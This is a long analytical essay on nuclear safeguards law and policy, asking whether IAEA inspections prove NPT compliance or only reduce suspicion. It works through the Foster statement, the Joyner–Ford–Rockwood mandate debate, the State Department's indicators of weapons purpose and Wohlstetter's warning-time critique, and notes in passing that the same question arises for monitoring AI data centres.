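# Whether inspection and monitoring establish compliance or only reduce suspicion

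## Safeguards, compliance and the 1968 statement that posed the question

Inspection and monitoring check whether a party to an agreement keeps its promises. Inspectors visit sites, read records and take measurements, and cameras and seals record what happens between visits. If inspectors find a breach, the result is fairly easy to interpret. A clean inspection is harder to interpret, because it might establish that the party complies or might only give others less reason to suspect it.

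The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded by governments in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear programmes in most countries. In a July 1968 statement to the United States Senate about the new Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an American official asked, in nearly these words, whether inspection establishes compliance or only reduces suspicion. The same question now arises over proposals to monitor the data centres that run AI systems and to audit the companies that develop them.

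### What the treaty forbids, requires and allows

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All five had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and Articles II, III and IV set out most of what that status involves.

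Under Article II, such a state promises not to receive nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices from anyone, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or receive help in manufacturing them. The treaty does not define "manufacture". *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, lists some of the questions this leaves open, such as whether a state manufactures a weapon only when it finishes one or already when it makes components or does the research.

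Article III obliges the same states to accept safeguards, the declarations, measurements and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their stated aim is to verify that the state fulfils its treaty obligations, so as to prevent "diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses" to weapons. In IAEA practice, diversion includes moving material to unknown purposes as well as to weapons, so inspectors need not trace where it went. The procedures are narrower than the aim because they apply only to nuclear material, not to the other things a weapon needs. In *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020), Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, safeguards specialists from Australia, Russia and the United States, suggest that the drafters kept to what the IAEA could verify at the time. They add that nobody can produce a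 nuclear weapon without nuclear material.

Rosenthal and colleagues point out that a state that made the non-nuclear parts of a bomb might violate the treaty without breaking its safeguards agreement. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told an interviewer in 2005 that the agency had no all-encompassing mandate "to look for every computer study on weaponization" (quoted in Kerr 2009, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a report for the US Congress).

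Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all members to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they conform to Articles I and II. Article I is the matching promise by nuclear-weapon states not to hand over weapons or help others make them. The first American and Soviet drafts did not include this right. Negotiators added it when it became clear that many states, especially developing countries, would probably not support a treaty without it.

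These articles are hard to reconcile because peaceful and military nuclear programs share technology, mainly uranium enrichment. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to raise the concentration of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors run on low-enriched uranium. If the operator carries the process further, the same machines produce highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons but also fuels some reactors. Rosenthal and colleagues note that an operator can, in principle, convert a centrifuge plant rapidly from one product to the other. Plutonium poses a similar problem. Reactors create it in their fuel, and once a state has chemically separated it from the spent fuel, it can be used in new fuel or in bombs. Article IV may therefore protect the centrifuge an inspector examines, or Article II may forbid it, depending on what the state intends to do with the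 product.

### An ordinary safeguards cycle

A non-nuclear-weapon state accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material through a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The routine steps under the agreement are declaration, accounts, seals and cameras, inspection, and a yearly conclusion.

The state begins by declaring its nuclear material and the places that store, process or use it, and it completes a design questionnaire for each facility. Under current practice, it sends preliminary plans before construction starts and an as-built version at least 180 days before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors visit during construction to compare the building with the drawings and check that it has no features designed to conceal a diversion. The state and the IAEA then agree on the places where inspectors will measure material and install equipment.

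Facility operators keep accounts of nuclear material much as a bank keeps accounts of money. A plant has one or more "material balance areas", such as a storage vault or a reactor core, and the operator records everything that enters or leaves each one. Periodically the operator also measures what is physically there. The gap between the books and the measurement is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

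MUF = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

Suppose an area starts with 1,000 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. The books show 1,050 kg. If the operator measures 1,048 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. Measurements of weight, volume and enrichment all carry some error, so a small gap is normal and has to be compared with the size of those errors. If they could plausibly account for 3 kg, a gap of 2 kg is no cause for alarm, although a small amount could still have been lost.

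Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, and a camera records movements in a store or a process hall. Together with the visits, they give inspectors continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material is, so inspectors do not have to remeasure everything. The model safeguards agreement treats accountancy as the fundamental measure and these devices as important complements. A camera failure does not show whether material was diverted, but the IAEA has to investigate until it can explain the gap.

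During inspections, IAEA staff check the operator's records against the state's reports, count and weigh items, and take samples for analysis. They may make some routine visits unannounced. The IAEA plans inspections around the amount of material that might suffice for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium) and the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The resulting detection goals are one month for fresh fuel containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-year goal dates from when most enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which took longer to convert. Rosenthal and colleagues think a goal set for centrifuges would be much shorter. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

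At the end of each year's cycle, the IAEA draws a conclusion whose wording differs from state to state. In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force. Of these, 137 also had an Additional Protocol, an agreement available since 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access. For 75 of the 137, the IAEA found that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities, which it calls the broader conclusion. For 61, it concluded this only about the material those states had declared. The European Union (2026) reported the same figure of 75 to the IAEA's governing board, with evaluation still under way for 63 more states. The IAEA says it can no longer draw any conclusion for a group of states that have little nuclear material and still operate under an early exemption from most procedures.

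The two wordings reflect two properties of a declaration. A declaration is correct if what the state reported is accurate, and complete if the state reported everything it had to. A state can report one plant accurately and leave out another. A declaration can also be correct but incomplete about a single plant. The operator of a centrifuge hall, for example, might account for every kilogram of declared uranium while running undeclared uranium through the same machines. For that reason, the IAEA began in the early 1980s to plan its inspections of declared plants around both properties. Lawyers still disagree about how far a comprehensive safeguards agreement also obliges the agency to search for undeclared material elsewhere.

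### Who monitors, who verifies and who judges

People often use "monitoring", "verification" and "compliance" loosely, which makes the argument over safeguards hard to follow. Monitoring means collecting information about an activity through instruments, records or observers. IAEA inspectors do this, and so do governments with their own satellites and intelligence services. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Under a safeguards agreement, the IAEA's staff do this by comparing what they have collected with what the state declared and trying to explain any discrepancy.

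Under the IAEA's founding statute, inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board, rather than the inspectors, formally judges whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement. If it finds a breach, it calls for a remedy and reports the matter to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Board settles most business by consensus but has had to vote on several of these cases. Its members are governments, so its finding is a political act even though they work from a technical report.

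Kerr observes that the treaty itself, unlike the safeguards agreement, contains no mechanism for deciding that a member has violated it, and that neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly is responsible for adjudicating violations. A conference of the treaty's members could make that decision. In September 2005, for example, the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, and the Security Council later imposed sanctions, but by the time Kerr wrote in 2009 the Council had never declared Iran in violation of the treaty. Governments can judge on their own authority whether a state has complied with Article II, as the US State Department did about Iran in 2005.

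### The Foster statement

Negotiators had struggled with the word "manufacture" well before the treaty was ready. A Soviet draft of September 1965 would have forbidden states even to "prepare for the manufacture" of nuclear weapons. Shaker, a diplomat in Egypt's delegation to the talks, records the response of Sweden's representative, Alva Myrdal, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980). She told the conference that manufacture involved many steps. A ban on only the final act would come late in the chain of decisions, while a ban that reached back to politicians' first thoughts or to laboratory research would be difficult to apply and unwelcome. She asked whether negotiators could find a link in the middle. The final text does not specify one. It omits the words about preparation and leaves "manufacture" undefined.

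Other governments wanted to know how that would affect their civilian industries. In November 1967 Switzerland told the conference's American and Soviet co-chairmen that, in its interpretation, mining uranium, enriching it, extracting plutonium from used fuel and making heavy water did not count as manufacture when done for civil purposes. American representatives also faced questions during the negotiations about what Article II covered, and their reply addressed both purpose and safeguards.

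That reply became public on 10 July 1968, nine days after the treaty opened for signature. William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was testifying before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and quoted it in a written answer to a question about what Article II prohibits. The interpretation in the Foster statement therefore predates his testimony. It carries weight because it shows how one of the treaty's two main drafters understood the text, but not all the parties adopted it.

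In its reply, the United States gave no definition. It thought a comprehensive one was impossible to formulate at that stage, and doubted that any general rule could cover every imaginable situation. Instead it offered observations, the first of which was that facts indicating that an activity was meant to produce a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". Foster's examples were the construction of a prototype device and the production of components with no other conceivable use. Both are easy cases because the purpose is clear from the object itself, which is not true of enriched uranium.

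Foster said that placing an activity under safeguards "would not, in and of itself, settle the question" of whether it complied with the treaty, though it would be "helpful in allaying any suspicion of non-compliance". He gave no reason, but his remark about purpose suggests one. Inspectors measure material, and the accounts can balance under more than one plan for using it. A state could run a fully safeguarded plant for years in order to have the uranium and trained staff ready when it decided to build a weapon.

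Foster then listed activities that the United States would not regard as violations in themselves. Neither enrichment nor the stockpiling of fissionable material for a peaceful programme would violate Article II "so long as these activities were safeguarded under Article III". He also called the development of plutonium-fuelled power reactors under safeguards, including research on the properties of metallic plutonium, "clearly permitted". That allowance is generous, since weapon makers use plutonium in metallic form.

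It is hard to apply both the remark about safeguards and the list of permitted activities to the same state. Suppose a country enriches uranium in a declared plant. Its accounts balance and its seals are intact, but it has no reactor that needs the fuel. Another government can cite the remark to argue that compliance is still an open question, and treat the missing reactor as evidence of a weapons purpose. The country can cite the list and reply that the United States said this activity was not a violation. Safeguards are a piece of evidence about whether an activity is lawful according to the remark, but the list comes close to making them the condition for its being lawful.

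A reader can reconcile the two. Foster listed enrichment "in connection with a peaceful program", and said only that such activities were not violations *per se*. On this reading a state needs both a peaceful programme and safeguards, and other facts can still count against it. This is probably the better interpretation, since it contradicts no sentence of the statement. But it removes much of the reassurance, because a state that accepted inspection to show that its programme was peaceful must also show this by some other means. The reading also fits the passage on plutonium reactors less well, because the only condition Foster attached there was safeguards. Shaker concluded cautiously from the text that safeguards would "help to clarify the situation" with respect to manufacture.

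Lawyers, inspectors and governments have since given four answers to the question Foster left open. Some hold that an activity under safeguards counts as compliant until someone shows a breach. Others say that compliance depends on the activity's purpose, and that safeguards can only reduce suspicion. A third view is that inspection can establish compliance if it is broad enough to cover undeclared sites as well as declared ones. The fourth is that inspection has a certain probability of detecting a violation, and that probability limits how much a clean result can show.

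## The view that a safeguarded activity is presumed compliant

Supporters of a presumption of compliance can cite Foster's list, in which safeguarded enrichment was not a violation in itself. They can also cite international courts, which generally expect the party that alleges a violation to prove it. But no clause in the safeguards agreements states the presumption, so its supporters have to infer it from clauses about other things.

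Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, is the best-known legal advocate of this view. He set out his position in *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate*, a September 2012 post on the blog Arms Control Law that responded to an IAEA report on Iran. The agency had verified that Iran was not diverting its declared nuclear material. But it said that because Iran was not cooperating as it should and did not apply the Additional Protocol, the agency could not give "credible assurance" that Iran had no undeclared material, or conclude that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful activities.

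Joyner argued that the IAEA could lawfully check only declared material. Since Iran passed that check in every report, he concluded that it was in full compliance with its safeguards agreement. He did not claim to have shown that Iran was complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He wrote that hidden nuclear work might well breach the treaty, but that states had not given the IAEA a general role in investigating such breaches.

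The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an American magazine, then ran a three-round debate between Joyner, the former American non-proliferation official Christopher Ford, and the verification specialist Andreas Persbo. Ford reprinted the debate as *IAEA Legal Standards* (2012). In 2014 Joyner took up the question again with Laura Rockwood, who had spent 28 years in the IAEA's legal office.

Iran has argued along the same lines. In *Understanding the IAEA's Mandate in Iran* (2012), Heinonen, Albright and Kittrie attributed such arguments to "Iran and a few academics" and called them "patently false". In March 2013 Tom Coppen of Utrecht University told Joyner that Iran had just made one of his points to the IAEA's Board. Joyner published the message below another Arms Control Law post, *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013).

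### The case for the presumption

Joyner starts from the purpose of inspection. In *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974), Iran accepts safeguards "for the exclusive purpose of verifying" that nuclear material does not go into weapons or other explosive devices. Joyner infers that inspectors may not pursue other questions, however important. In *Iran's Nuclear Program and the Legal Mandate of the IAEA* (published by the legal news site JURIST, 2011), he applied this to suspected warhead research. He thought the IAEA had no authority to examine such work unless it was directly connected with fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion.

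He is right that the agreement does not prohibit warhead research. But such research can be evidence about whether a state is hiding uranium, because a state that tests bomb parts has a reason to hide it. Persbo (2012), in *Agreements should be kept*, defended the IAEA's inquiries on that ground. The "exclusive purpose" clause limits the purpose of inspections but does not restrict which material inspectors may look for, and undeclared uranium can be used in a bomb as easily as declared uranium.

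Joyner next argues that an international organisation has only the powers that states give it. The IAEA gets its powers from its statute and from its agreement with each state. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the model for all comprehensive agreements, and the states that negotiated it took care to limit those powers. Inspectors may ask only for the minimum information they need and must avoid "undue interference" in peaceful activities. On routine visits they normally go only to agreed points within a plant. A state that signed on those terms can fairly object when the IAEA asks for more than they allow.

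The IAEA has sometimes acknowledged wanting more than a state's agreements require. In 2006 ElBaradei listed steps that the Board expected of Iran, including access to individuals and to certain military-owned workshops, and wrote that they went beyond the formal requirements of both the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. The Security Council then ordered Iran to take the steps the Board required. Joyner argued that the Council could bind Iran but could not enlarge the IAEA's mandate. The legal scholar Barry Kellman, in a comment on Joyner's post, called this formalism, because the Council had obliged Iran to give the IAEA the cooperation it asked for. The two disagreed only narrowly, since Joyner accepted that Iran was violating the Council's resolution and denied only that this put it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

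Iran has since stretched the principle further. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* lists the conditions for resuming cooperation, including the security of Iran's facilities and scientists. That December, *Iran-IAEA re-engagement hinges on technical mandate, political neutrality* (Ahmadi, 2025) reported Iran's position that inspectors could visit the damaged sites only under a special protocol, because nobody had attacked safeguarded facilities before. However, Israel had bombed a safeguarded Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iran has good reason to worry about safety and security at the damaged sites, but they hold declared material, which even Joyner places within the IAEA's mandate. The lack of a procedure for bombed buildings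 does not cancel the duty to account for that material.

Joyner warned in the last round of the Bulletin debate that an IAEA with unlimited discretion could choose any standard of evidence and make Iran "prove the negative". A state can show inspectors the uranium it has, but it cannot prove that there is none elsewhere, because however many buildings it opens, others remain. A state required to prove this would therefore stay under suspicion permanently.

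Rockwood accepts the premise in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, a 2014 article in Arms Control Today. She quotes Hans Blix, the IAEA's head in the 1990s, who told the Board that no safeguards system could provide "absolute assurance". But she replies that inspectors can still look for signs of undeclared work. In Iraq in 2003 they found none and concluded with high confidence, correctly, that the country had not restarted its weapons programme. Joyner's argument therefore defeats a demand for certainty, but it does not excuse a state from answering a particular question, such as why inspectors found uranium particles at a site where it had declared no uranium.

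States also rely on the procedure they accepted. They let inspectors into their plants partly to get a conclusion they can show their neighbours, and they lose much of that benefit if the IAEA can complete the agreed checks and still leave the question of compliance unresolved. In the second round, Joyner reasoned similarly about Iran's past. He conceded that in 2004 the IAEA had properly found Iran to have broken its safeguards obligations, but argued that Iran had since remedied the breach by putting all the facilities concerned under safeguards. Persbo answered that governments could hardly ignore the history.

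I would put the entitlement more narrowly than Joyner does.

A state that passes the check on its declared material can expect the IAEA to report that it passed, as the agency did for Iran every time. Passing does not entitle the state to a broader statement about material that nobody examined.

The last argument is that judging compliance by how much others suspect a state treats states unequally, because two states with the same record can get different verdicts. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, wrote in 2010 that the agency could use its sentence about Iran for any state without an Additional Protocol, such as Egypt or Brazil. The sentence did not imply specific grounds for suspicion. Persbo counted more than 50 states in the same position, yet few were the subject of regular individual reports. In 2012 Russia and other states objected to the IAEA's plans to evaluate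 each country as a whole, partly because they feared political and subjective judgements.

These complaints have some merit, but they do not favour Joyner's test over others. The IAEA would also treat states equally if it asked all of them whether their declarations were complete. It can still treat states equally while looking harder at one that has concealed material before, provided it would do the same to any other state with that record.

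### The dispute over Article 2

Joyner's claim that the IAEA may check only declared material depends largely on one sentence in Article 2 of Iran's agreement. It gives the agency both a right and an obligation to see that safeguards apply, "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" in the country. In practice, this material is uranium, plutonium and thorium. Other comprehensive agreements follow the same model, so the dispute applies to them too.

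Ford (2012), in *"All" materials means all materials*, relied on the word "all". He wrote that Joyner's reading would make the article cover only what Iran chose to declare. On that reading, Iran would not have been in breach when it secretly converted uranium and separated plutonium, and it could remove its enrichment plants from safeguards by deleting them from its declaration.

Joyner pointed out that Ford had replaced "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement" with an ellipsis. He read those words as confining the IAEA to the procedures in the rest of the document, which are essentially a declaration by the state and a check that it is correct. Without that limit, he argued, inspectors could go anywhere and demand anything, and no state would have signed. Ford denied claiming that the IAEA had such power. He thought the agreement made the agency responsible for all material but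 gave it too few tools to carry out that responsibility. Joyner found this absurd, and in *A Response to Laura Rockwood*, on Arms Control Law, he asked why negotiators would grant an authority and supply the means for only half of it. He concluded that the agency's "verification tools equal its authority".

Ford's examples prove less than he thought. Joyner described the declaration as covering all of a state's fissile material, so even on Joyner's reading, a state that hid a plant would break the agreement. But inspectors could not search for the plant, and might learn of it only if someone told them.

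Even so, Ford's reading of the text is more convincing. "In accordance with the terms" most naturally describes how the IAEA applies safeguards, while "all" describes what they apply to. The agency can hardly ensure that safeguards cover all material if it examines only the material they already cover. The drafting history also supports this reading. Rockwood reports that one government proposed limiting inspection "solely" to material that the state had reported, and that the negotiators explicitly rejected this. Joyner's reply to her does not address this point.

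### Special inspections

The agreement also allows the IAEA to seek a special inspection if it considers the state's information and explanations, together with the results of routine visits, inadequate for it to meet its responsibilities. Such an inspection can cover additional information and places. Persbo, in his closing essay, asked why the agency would need this power if the agreement concerned only declared material.

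In 2014 Joyner accepted that special inspections are meant for material a state has failed to declare. He argued that they are the IAEA's only way to pursue such material, and that they need the state's permission. This is a large concession, because an agreement with a procedure for undeclared material is not concerned with declared material alone. The remaining disagreement is over how the IAEA may pursue its doubts.

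Persbo overstated inspectors' power when he wrote that they could "go anywhere, see anything". According to David Fischer's official history of the IAEA, which Joyner quotes, access was unlimited only when the Board considered a special inspection necessary and the state agreed, or when the Board decided that one was urgent and essential. So the Board can still demand access after a state refuses. Under Article 18 of Iran's agreement, it can call on the government to act without delay, even if a dispute is already in arbitration. But inspectors cannot force their way in. In February 1993 the Board declared access to further information and locations in North Korea "essential and urgent", and North Korea did not provide it.

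Some critics accept that the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared material but not that it may search for them. Rockwood replies that people who do not look are unlikely to find anything. The text partly supports her, since the agency cannot decide whether a state's information is adequate without first assessing what might be missing. That justifies studying satellite images, trade records and open publications, but it does not give inspectors a right to enter any building they choose.

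### Practice before and after 1991

Joyner's position is better supported for the first two decades. Fischer described the original system as largely an audit of the state's nuclear accounts. ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA's legal office from 1984 to 1993, later wrote that for decades others had expected the agency to verify only what states declared. Rockwood herself calls the narrow view "then-conventional", though she also calls it "ill-founded" and says that inspectors had kept to declared sites for practical reasons rather than legal ones.

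The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 changed the practice. That September the Board and the IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states sit, asked the agency to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to ensure that all material in peaceful activities was under safeguards, and a year later it applied the same approach to North Korea. Joyner considers this a revision that the United States promoted after the Gulf War. Rockwood stresses that the Board took these decisions before anyone had proposed an Additional Protocol.

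The two sides also disputed the minutes of a March 1995 Board meeting. The IAEA cited the chairman's summing-up that the safeguards system "should be designed" to verify both correctness and completeness. Joyner objected in 2012 that the Board had never adopted this text, and that delegates from the Philippines, Brazil and China had expressed reservations about it. In February 2013 the IAEA cited another part of the record, in which the Board accepted the summing-up by consensus as the "broad majority view". Joyner acknowledged the decision but gave it no legal weight. He also read "should be designed" as referring to new powers that states had not yet granted.

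Joyner is right that the Board cannot settle the meaning of a safeguards agreement by itself. The agreement is a treaty between the IAEA and one state, and Article 22 of Iran's version sends most unresolved disputes about interpretation to arbitration. But later practice can help interpret a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on its meaning. Persbo noted that the General Conference had recently repeated the formula about correctness and completeness, and he found no record of any state objecting. Iran was contesting the point in the Board by the following March, so its earlier silence is only modest evidence that it agreed. The practice before 1991 is no stronger evidence for Joyner's view, because what inspectors did does not show what the agreement forbade.

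### Why states needed an Additional Protocol

Joyner asks why states negotiated the Additional Protocol if the IAEA could already verify completeness. The protocol requires a state to report more, including fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. It lets inspectors visit any place on a declared site, typically at 24 hours' notice rather than a week's, and take environmental samples elsewhere. Joyner adds that on Rockwood's reading the protocol would even reduce the IAEA's powers, because it limits access that would otherwise be unrestricted.

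That last point works only against a claim to unlimited access, which Ford expressly rejected and Rockwood did not make. Rockwood answers the main question by separating the IAEA's duty from its means of fulfilling it. The basic agreement already obliges the IAEA to verify completeness, but gives it little beyond special inspections, which are confrontational and which it has almost never used. The protocol makes wider access routine. Similarly, a tax office that must check whether people report all their income has good reason to ask for access to bank records.

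Joyner's objection still has some merit as a complaint that states are pressured to accept the protocol. States may decline it, but the IAEA then withholds its broader conclusion. Ford presents the protocol as protecting honest states, because it lets the agency resolve doubts that might otherwise go to the Security Council. A government that had declined the protocol could reasonably reply that the choice was less free than it had seemed.

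### Showing a breach and looking for one

Joyner conflates two claims: that inspectors may consider only declared material, and that a state counts as compliant until someone shows a breach. A lawyer can reject the first and still accept the second. Persbo, borrowing from Blix, compares the IAEA to a tax inspector, who checks that the income on a return is accurate and may also ask whether the taxpayer left anything out. The inspector can ask about omissions without treating the taxpayer as a tax evader.

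The view that safeguards cover only declared material is hard to defend. It fits the practice before 1991, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "all" and with special inspections, and it revives a proposal that the negotiators rejected. The presumption of compliance is easier to defend. When the IAEA reports that it cannot rule out undeclared material, it is describing what it knows, and a state does not break its safeguards agreement by declining the Additional Protocol. However, the presumption does not fully protect a state, because the Board may report it to the Security Council when the IAEA is "not able to verify" that the state has diverted nothing.

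Limiting inspections to declared material also weakens the presumption Joyner wants to defend. Suppose two states have clean accounts, but one has a secret enrichment plant. If inspectors may look for undeclared work and find none in either country, other governments have some reason to treat both as compliant. But inspectors who may look only at declared plants have no chance to find the secret one, so their finding no breach is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist.

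## The view that purpose decides and safeguards only reduce suspicion

Joyner distinguished between Iran's compliance with its safeguards agreement and its compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters of a purpose test make the same distinction but care more about the treaty. They argue that a state can pass every inspection and still violate the treaty. Article II forbids the state to make nuclear weapons, whereas inspectors check whether nuclear material has been diverted from peaceful use.

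On this view, a government that keeps enriched uranium in a declared store for a later bomb is already breaking Article II, even if its accounts balance, because the stockpile is a step in making a weapon. Article IV would not protect the government, because its purpose is not peaceful. Foster's remark that safeguards would not settle the question fits this view well. The United States government has been the main official defender of this view.

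### The State Department's five indicators

In August 2005 the State Department published its assessment of how other countries were keeping their arms control commitments. As Kerr describes it, the assessment cited Foster's testimony and held that judgements under Article II "must look at the totality of the facts", including a state's purpose. The Department gave no formula for weighing those facts. It listed five indicators of a possible weapons purpose:

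- nuclear facilities that the state has not declared;
- procurement that does not fit a civil programme, such as purchases through secret networks or front companies, or with false statements about end use;
- more security than a peaceful civil installation would need;
- a pattern of safeguards violations that looks deliberate rather than careless;
- a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes but a great deal of sense for weapons.

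Three months earlier, Ford (2005) had given nearly the same list in *NPT Article IV*, a statement he delivered for the United States to a conference of the treaty's members. He listed deception of the IAEA as a separate item and called the items "warning signs", which is a good description because none of them amounts to making a weapon. He also said that states should be open enough about their activities to demonstrate their peaceful intent, which puts much of the burden of proof on them.

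The Department's general examples of the fifth indicator included a country that produces heavy water although all its civil reactors use ordinary water, and a country that wants to make all its own fuel for too few reactors to justify the cost. Iran said it was enriching uranium for its present and future power reactors. The Department replied that Russia had committed to supplying fuel for the Bushehr reactor for its whole working life, and that Iran's known uranium reserves were too small for the programme it planned. It added that Iran wasted more energy by burning off natural gas than that programme could ever produce. These points, together with the secrecy and the hidden purchases, led the Department to conclude that Iran was trying to manufacture nuclear weapons, in violation of Article II.

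Most of the indicators have innocent explanations on their own. A government that expects foreign suppliers to refuse it may buy in secret, and one that fears an air raid may put a civil plant underground. The Department therefore looked at all the facts together. Fear of attack might explain a buried plant, but it does not explain why the same country falsified its customs papers and has no reactor that needs the fuel. The combined evidence is weaker if the indicators share a cause. A state under an export embargo, for example, might buy secretly, hide the purchases from inspectors and build at a loss because it cannot rely on imported fuel.

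### One clean result, two countries

Two imaginary countries each run a declared centrifuge plant. In both, the uranium accounts balance, the seals are intact, and the IAEA finds no diversion. Country A bought its equipment openly and sells its enriched uranium to power companies. Country B once hid a centrifuge workshop, bought parts through front companies, and has only one power reactor, with a lifetime supply of foreign fuel.

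Before the inspection, an outside government considers three explanations for each plant. The state may be making reactor fuel, it may be building up declared uranium for a later bomb, or it may already be diverting uranium from the plant. Suppose, generously, that inspectors would be certain to notice diversion. A clean result then rules out the last explanation but leaves the relative probability of the other two unchanged. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

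| Explanation | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making reactor fuel | 90% | 92% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Stockpiling for a later bomb | 8% | 8% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Diverting now | 2% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

For country B, the "after" figure for stockpiling is 50 ÷ (30 + 50), or 62.5 per cent. The inspection has lowered the probability of some weapons purpose from 70 per cent to 62.5 per cent, so it has reduced suspicion, as Foster said it would, but left most of it in place. For country A, the same result lowers the probability from 10 per cent to about 8, and most governments would have treated A as compliant anyway.

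The inspection does so little to reduce suspicion of B because a clean result is just as likely if the uranium is for a later bomb as if it is for fuel. More inspections of the same kind would not change that. Time might help a little, since after twenty years of restraint outsiders could reasonably think that a government determined to build a bomb would have acted by now. B could do more for its reputation by selling its uranium abroad, building reactors that need it, or explaining the front companies. Inspectors who only check whether the plant's accounts balance would not learn about any of these.

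Supporters of the presumption of compliance would call this unequal treatment. But the test both countries passed covered only diversion, and governments could reach the same verdict on both only by ignoring their evidence about B's purpose.

### When inspection cannot warn in time

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, also distrusted clean inspection results, but his argument does not require anyone to work out a state's purpose. In his 1976 essay *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules*, which Sokolski reprinted in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010), he warned that many countries could soon come "within hours of a bomb" without plainly violating their agreements. They could lawfully collect plutonium or highly enriched uranium under inspection, and inspectors would have no diversion to report until the last moment. He wrote that a country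 following the rules of the time could get closer to exploding a plutonium weapon than the United States was in the spring of 1947, when its bombs were in pieces and it had no skilled teams to assemble them.

He thought safeguards were useful only if they gave other governments time to act:

warning time = time from diversion to finished bomb − time inspectors need to notice

How much time that leaves depends on the material. Plutonium is hard to recover from used reactor fuel because the fuel is intensely radioactive. Workers must handle tons of it by remote control behind thick shielding to recover a few kilograms, in a plant that Wohlstetter estimated would cost $75 million to $100 million. Fresh fuel made from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides needs no such shielding. He estimated that a $235,000 laboratory could extract 5 kg of plutonium from it a day, and that turning the plutonium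 into metal would take no more than a week. The country could design the weapon and test its non-nuclear parts beforehand.

At that rate, a country with the laboratory ready would need two days to extract 8 kg of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as possibly enough for one bomb, and would have it in metal form about a week later. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of fresh plutonium fuel within one month. Inspectors could therefore meet that goal and still give warning too late, three weeks after the metal was ready.

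Industry officials in several countries answered that plutonium from power reactors was useless or nearly useless for bombs. Long use in a reactor adds the isotope plutonium-240, which can set off the explosion too early and weaken it. Wohlstetter accepted that yields would be lower and less predictable, but not that they would be harmless. Before the bombing of Nagasaki, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, put the chance of a yield below 1,000 tons of TNT at about 2 per cent, and did not expect a yield much lower than that unless a component failed. That bomb used much purer plutonium, but Wohlstetter argued that even an explosion at the bottom of the range would be enormous.

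The idea that inspection cannot cope with some activities is older than the treaty. In 1946 the American Baruch Plan proposed that an international authority own every dangerous nuclear activity, because its drafters thought inspection alone would not work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Wohlstetter observed that governments had since come to rely on inspection alone.

Henry Sokolski, who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in the United States, turned this into a legal argument. He reads the right to peaceful nuclear energy as conditional on Article III as well as Articles I and II, and notes that the treaty's members used that wording in 2000. He thinks inspectors cannot reliably detect diversion early enough for anyone to stop it when the case involves enrichment, separated plutonium, or large programmes in hostile states, so he doubts that the treaty protects such activities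 as "peaceful".

The technical half of this argument is stronger than the legal half. Article III does not forbid an activity merely because safeguards cover it badly. Foster expressly said that safeguarded enrichment was not in itself a violation. In May 1968 the American ambassador to the United Nations, Arthur Goldberg, told the General Assembly that the treaty would make nuclear power technology more accessible, including fast breeder reactors, which produce more fissionable material than they consume. *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the treaty's history, concludes that the negotiators left the right to nuclear energy largely undefined where it involved producing bomb material. India and Brazil were then claiming a right to develop nuclear energy without restriction, and even Nigeria, Mexico and Ethiopia, which had no nuclear power programmes, opposed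 limits on it.

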